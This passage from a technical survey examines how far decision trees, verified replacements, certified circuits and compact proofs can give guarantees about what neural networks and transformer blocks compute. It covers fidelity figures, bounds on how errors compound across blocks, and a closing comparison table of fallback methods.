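Fidelity on test data ranged from 86.8% on HIGGS to 99.96% on *occupancy*, where C5 trees grown on the raw features did about as well. Going through the hidden layer helped most on *balance*, where it raised fidelity from 84.6% to 97.5%, but on *ionosphere* it lowered fidelity from 95.9% to 93.3%.

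These figures could depend on what the C5 tree was trained on, which the published description leaves unclear. Nguyen and colleagues describe training it on the network's predictions in one passage and on the "labels of instances" in another. The HIGGS networks are right only 72% of the time, so a tree trained on the correct answers would lose fidelity for that reason alone. The tree should be trained on the network's predictions.

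The guarantee is reduced to a measurement of fidelity on test data. As with any surrogate tree, this measurement applies to inputs from the same source as those data.

### Converting one block of a language model

A transformer passes each token's list of numbers through a stack of blocks. Each block contains an attention layer and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a fully connected network that processes each token separately. Both add their results to the token's list. If the MLP uses ReLU, an exactly equivalent decision tree exists, and its inputs are the normalised numbers that the MLP receives.

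GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019, shows how large that tree would be. It has 12 blocks, 768 numbers per token and 3,072 neurons in each MLP. Each MLP uses GELU, so a finite tree could only approximate it. Even if ReLU replaced GELU, the full tree for one MLP would have about 10^925 leaves, and the upper bound on the number of regions would still exceed 10^740.

Data-driven pruning would cut the number of leaves to at most the number of tokens in the dataset, but each path would still have 3,072 tests with 769 numbers each. Because the MLP has only one hidden layer, these 2.4 million numbers are its first-layer weights and biases. Every full path contains the same tests, and only the answers differ. Each leaf adds a table of about 590,000 numbers. The tree would describe the block correctly but would be too large for anyone to read.

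A smaller tree would still describe the block exactly, but its tests would apply to the block's inputs rather than to words. A test might compare a weighted sum of the 768 input numbers with zero. To find out which texts pass that test, the analyst would need to explain all the earlier blocks, including the attention layers that do not convert to trees.

*Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) proposed using the linear regions of a network's internal values as the basic units of interpretation. More recent researchers have looked for descriptions that are much shorter and no longer exact:

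- *Darkness Visible* (2026) presents the last MLP of GPT-2 Small as a routing program with 27 named neurons. The knowledge that the program routes remains spread over about 3,040 other neurons, and none of the earlier layers has a comparable structure.
- *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) extracts short programs from whole transformers in RASP, a small language for describing what transformers compute. The transformers had each learned a single synthetic task, and whether language models contain similar programs is an open question.

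Another approach replaces part of a block with a network that is easier to interpret. A transcoder imitates an MLP using one wide hidden layer, in which only a few neurons are active for any input. A sparse autoencoder has the same shape but reproduces the numbers it receives. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) prove bounds on the errors of such replacements. They create variants of a sentence by swapping some words for synonyms, then construct a region containing the numbers that reach a given layer for all these variants. A verifier then bounds how much the replacement can differ from the original anywhere in that region.

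For the sparse autoencoder at layer 1 of GPT-2, the error bound was typically below 1. An error of that size is not negligible, because replacing words with synonyms can shift the model's own numbers by about as much. The bounds were larger in later layers and generally larger for transcoders. A search for bad inputs also found larger errors in later layers, so the verifier's overestimates cannot fully explain the larger bounds there. Training the layer-6 autoencoder to be easy to verify cut its bound by about 90%.

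A transcoder that uses ReLU is piecewise linear, so an analyst could convert it into a decision tree that matches it everywhere. The bound on the transcoder's error would then become the tolerance e in a guarantee about the original MLP, and D would be the region that the verifier checked.

### How errors combine across blocks

Exact trees for successive blocks combine without loss, but if the trees match their blocks only most of the time, their errors can add up. Suppose a model has 24 blocks, and each block's tree gives exactly the block's output on 99% of the inputs that the block receives. If all 24 trees match on a given text, the final output is the same as the model's, because each tree passes the correct numbers to the next. At least one tree could fail on up to 24 × 1% = 24% of texts, so the analyst can guarantee only 76% agreement for the whole model.

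This calculation, the union bound, holds whether or not the trees fail on the same texts. If their failures were independent, agreement would be 0.99^24, or about 79%. Guaranteeing 99% agreement for the whole model would require each tree to match on about 99.96% of its inputs.

Each tree's agreement with its block has to be measured as a percentage of whole texts, because a block processes every token and a mismatch on any of them can change the result. If each of 24 trees matches on 99% of tokens, the upper bound on the failure rate for five-token texts is already 5 × 24 × 1% = 120%, which guarantees nothing. If the assembled model can run, comparing it directly with the original is much better. If the two models agree on all of 300 independent texts, the analyst can claim with 95% confidence that they agree on at least 99% of similar texts, regardless of how well each tree matches its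 block.

Replacements that are only approximately right raise a further problem, because later blocks can enlarge earlier errors. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) derives a bound for this case:

> error after block l ≤ K × (error after block l − 1) + error added by the replacement for block l

K is the largest factor by which a block can stretch the distance between two inputs. If each block adds an error of 0.01 and K = 1, the error after 24 blocks is at most 0.24. If K = 1.5, the bound is about 337.

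The paper applies this reasoning to crosscoders, which use a single set of features to reconstruct a model's internal values at many layers. The paper used TinyStories-Instruct-33M, a 33-million-parameter language model that writes simple stories. The bound was informative for a single MLP layer but too loose to be informative for the full model.

The bound for the MLP layers assumes that one feature dominates each neuron. In an ordinary crosscoder, the dominant feature accounted for only 30% of the total on average. A training penalty raised this to 80% but increased reconstruction error by 20%. The penalty reduces one source of error, but not by enough to make the bound for the whole model useful.

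Small errors can also compound inside a single layer. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) approximated a product of several matrices with a much simpler matrix, with little error. When they approximated each matrix separately and assumed the worst possible combination of errors, the resulting error bound was orders of magnitude larger than the real error and proved nothing. They suspect that in many cases no short argument can show why such errors don't add up in practice.

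When bounds hold only within a region, the analyst also has to connect the regions. Ladner and Althoff propose verifying each block separately, then checking that all of a block's possible outputs lie inside the region verified for the next block. They have not yet managed this for a whole model. For the GPT-2 autoencoder at layer 6, for example, the verified region is five times too small. They suggest retraining the model itself so that its outputs spread less, but the guarantee would then cover the retrained model, not the original.

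### Imitating the whole model with a surrogate tree

A surrogate tree imitates only the network's final output, so it works for any architecture and avoids the problem of joining blocks. Since TREPAN in the 1990s, researchers have mainly changed the kind of tree and how it learns. Frosst and Hinton's 2017 soft decision trees assign probabilities to the branches at each node, so they can learn from a network's outputs with the gradient methods used to train networks. Wan and colleagues observe that work of this kind used simple datasets such as MNIST, and that the methods perform poorly on standard image classification.

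VIPER, which Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama published in 2018, trains decision trees to imitate networks that control a system. The trees are simple enough to verify. For example, the researchers proved that a tree for a toy version of Pong never loses. That proof applies to the network only to the extent that the network chooses the same actions as the tree.

A proof about the tree can partly apply to the network if measurements show that the two usually agree. Suppose the tree provably keeps a system safe for 200 steps from any permitted starting state, and it agrees with the network in 99.9% of the states that the network visits in runs of that length. The expected number of disagreements in a run is 0.2, so at least 80% of the network's runs contain none. Those runs are identical to runs of the tree and therefore safe. Any remaining runs may be safe too, but the proof doesn't cover them.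 Agreement has to be measured on states that the network visits, because the tree may lead the system to different ones.

Growing a tree from examples gives no assurance of finding a small faithful tree, even if one exists. Boix-Adserà (2024), in *Towards a theory of model distillation*, proves that an algorithm with access to the network's internal values can find one efficiently under these conditions:

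- The inputs are lists of zeros and ones.
- The network already computes the same function as some decision tree with s nodes.
- For every path from the root of that tree, some fixed weighted sum of the network's neuron outputs equals 1 when an input follows the path and 0 when it does not. The weights must not be too large.

The last condition is a form of the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that networks store meaningful features as weighted sums of their neurons. For the path "x₁ is 1 and x₂ is 0", a neuron that computes ReLU(x₁ − x₂) meets the condition by itself, because it outputs 1 for that combination and 0 for the other three.

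If all inputs are equally likely, the algorithm finds an equivalent tree of size s in time polynomial in s, the numbers of features and neurons, and the sizes of the weights and neuron outputs. The best earlier algorithm, which only queried the network, needed slightly more than polynomial time in s. For other input distributions, the new algorithm's time and data requirements grow with 2^r, where r is the depth of the tree. This is manageable at depth 10, where 2^r is about a thousand, but not at depth 40, where it is about a trillion.

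Boix-Adserà also tested the algorithm on deep networks trained to learn a decision tree and recovered the trees. These networks were favourable cases, and he acknowledges that many networks compute functions with no small tree. An analyst usually cannot confirm in advance that a network trained on real data meets the conditions. The analyst can still run the algorithm and measure the fidelity of the result, but unless the conditions are known to hold, that measurement is the only guarantee.

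### Guarantees that need no tree

Some questions are narrow enough to answer on the network itself. A logic-based sufficient reason is a set of features whose current values guarantee the prediction, whatever values the other features take within the domain. At (0.9, 0.4) in the worked network, x₂ = 0.4 is a sufficient reason for class A (a positive output), because every input with x₂ < 0.625 is in that class. Fixing x₁ = 0.9 alone is not sufficient, because the output is −0.5 when x₂ is 0.8.

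The search is like removing unnecessary conditions from a path. The analyst frees one feature at a time, and it stays free only if a verifier proves that the prediction cannot change. A single pass takes one query per feature, or 784 for a 28×28 image, and leaves a set of fixed features, none of which can be dropped. The result is exact for one prediction, but it doesn't include slopes or show the steps in between. Each query can also take a lot of computation for a large network.

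In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) apply the same idea to the network's components. They look for a circuit, a small subset of neurons or filters that gives nearly the same scores as the whole network when the rest are set to fixed values. They use a verifier to check that the circuit's scores stay within a set bound of the network's for every input in a small region around given images. They remove components one at a time as long as the bound holds.

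This method was compared with the usual one, which checks the difference only on sampled images. The MNIST circuits consist of neurons, and the other circuits consist of convolutional filters.

| Dataset | Sampling: circuits that hold throughout the region | Sampling: size | Sampling: time | Certified: size | Certified: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 46.5% | 16.5 | 0.23 s | 19.2 | 2,971 s |
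| MNIST | 19.2% | 12.6 | 0.31 s | 15.8 | 612 s |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 27.6% | 28.9 | 0.11 s | 29.6 | 991 s |
| TaxiNet (aircraft taxiing) | 9.5% | 5.8 | 0.01 s | 6.8 | 180 s |

All the certified circuits hold throughout their regions by construction. They are only slightly larger than the sampled ones, so the main drawback is the time certification takes. The networks were small vision models from verification benchmarks, and Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that verifiers cannot yet handle state-of-the-art models.

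For transformers, *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) certifies statements about attention over a bounded set of changes to one input. For example, it certifies that the k tokens with the most attention stay the same. This supports a claim about where the model attends, but a claim about its output requires further proof.

Compact proofs extend a guarantee from the neighbourhood of one input to a model's overall performance. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes their general form as a program that takes the model's weights and an explanation of how the model works, and returns a provable lower bound on the model's accuracy. A good explanation lets the program skip most of the computation and still reach a high bound.

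Gross and colleagues tried this on 151 tiny transformers, each with one attention layer and no MLP. The models had learned to output the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. They inspected the weights and found that the models attend far more to larger numbers and copy the number they attend to. Increasing a number by 1 multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4.

| Proof | Average lower bound on accuracy | Operations |
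|---|---|---|
| Run the model on all 16.8 million inputs | 99.92% | 1.4 × 10^14 |
| Check only inputs with at most three different numbers | 95.3% | 34 million |
| Also use the explanation of how attention grows with size | 70.2% | 2 million |

The method in the middle row relies on a proof by Gross and colleagues that if a model gets certain simpler inputs right, it must also get the related inputs with four different numbers right. The method needs about four million times less computation than running every input, and the bound drops by less than five percentage points. The shorter proof in the last row assumes the worst about everything the explanation leaves out, so its bound drops much more.

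These proofs bound the model's accuracy, not the fidelity of the explanation. A bound close to the true accuracy is still evidence for the explanation, since a badly wrong explanation would make the proof fail or put the bound far below the true accuracy. Gross and colleagues found tighter bounds for models that fit the explanation better, but even for the type of proof where this trend was clearest, fit accounted for only about 41% of the variation in tightness.

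Later work has not yet extended the method to large models. *Interactions between crosscoder features* reports that Wu and colleagues (2025) used a more detailed explanation of networks that learn group operations, another small mathematical task, to obtain tighter bounds at the same proof length. The paper's own procedure would generate proofs from a crosscoder automatically instead of by hand, but its bound on the performance of the 33-million-parameter story model is vacuous.

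### Choosing a fallback

| Fallback | What the guarantee covers | What it leaves out | How to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact tree for the last layers | The output as a function of the features at the cut, for every input | How the features arise and what they mean | Proof of the conversion, then a comparison with the network |
| Neural-backed tree | The retrained tree's own decisions | The original network and the names of the nodes | Accuracy for the task, agreement with the original for fidelity, unseen classes for the names |
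| Extended C-Net | Nothing beyond measured agreement | Inputs unlike the test data | Agreement on new examples |
| Exact tree for one block | The block's output for any numbers it receives | Words, attention and the other blocks | Proof of the conversion |
| Replacement for one block | A bound on the error within a region | Inputs outside the region and the effect on later blocks | A verifier |
| Replacements for all blocks | Agreement as far as the combined errors allow | Often everything, because the bound becomes vacuous | The union bound or error recursion, or a direct comparison of whole models |
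| Surrogate tree for the whole model | Properties proved of the tree | The network wherever the two disagree | Agreement on inputs that the network meets in use |
| Tree recovered by Boix-Adserà's method | Equivalence with the network if the conditions hold | Networks with no small tree | Agreement on new examples, since the conditions are hard to confirm |
| Sufficient reason | One predicted class, for all values of the free features | The score and the steps that lead to it | One verifier query per feature |
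| Certified circuit | Nearly equal scores around given inputs | Inputs outside those regions | A verifier that runs network and circuit together |
| Compact proof | A lower bound on accuracy over a stated distribution | Agreement on individual inputs | Running the program that computes the bound |
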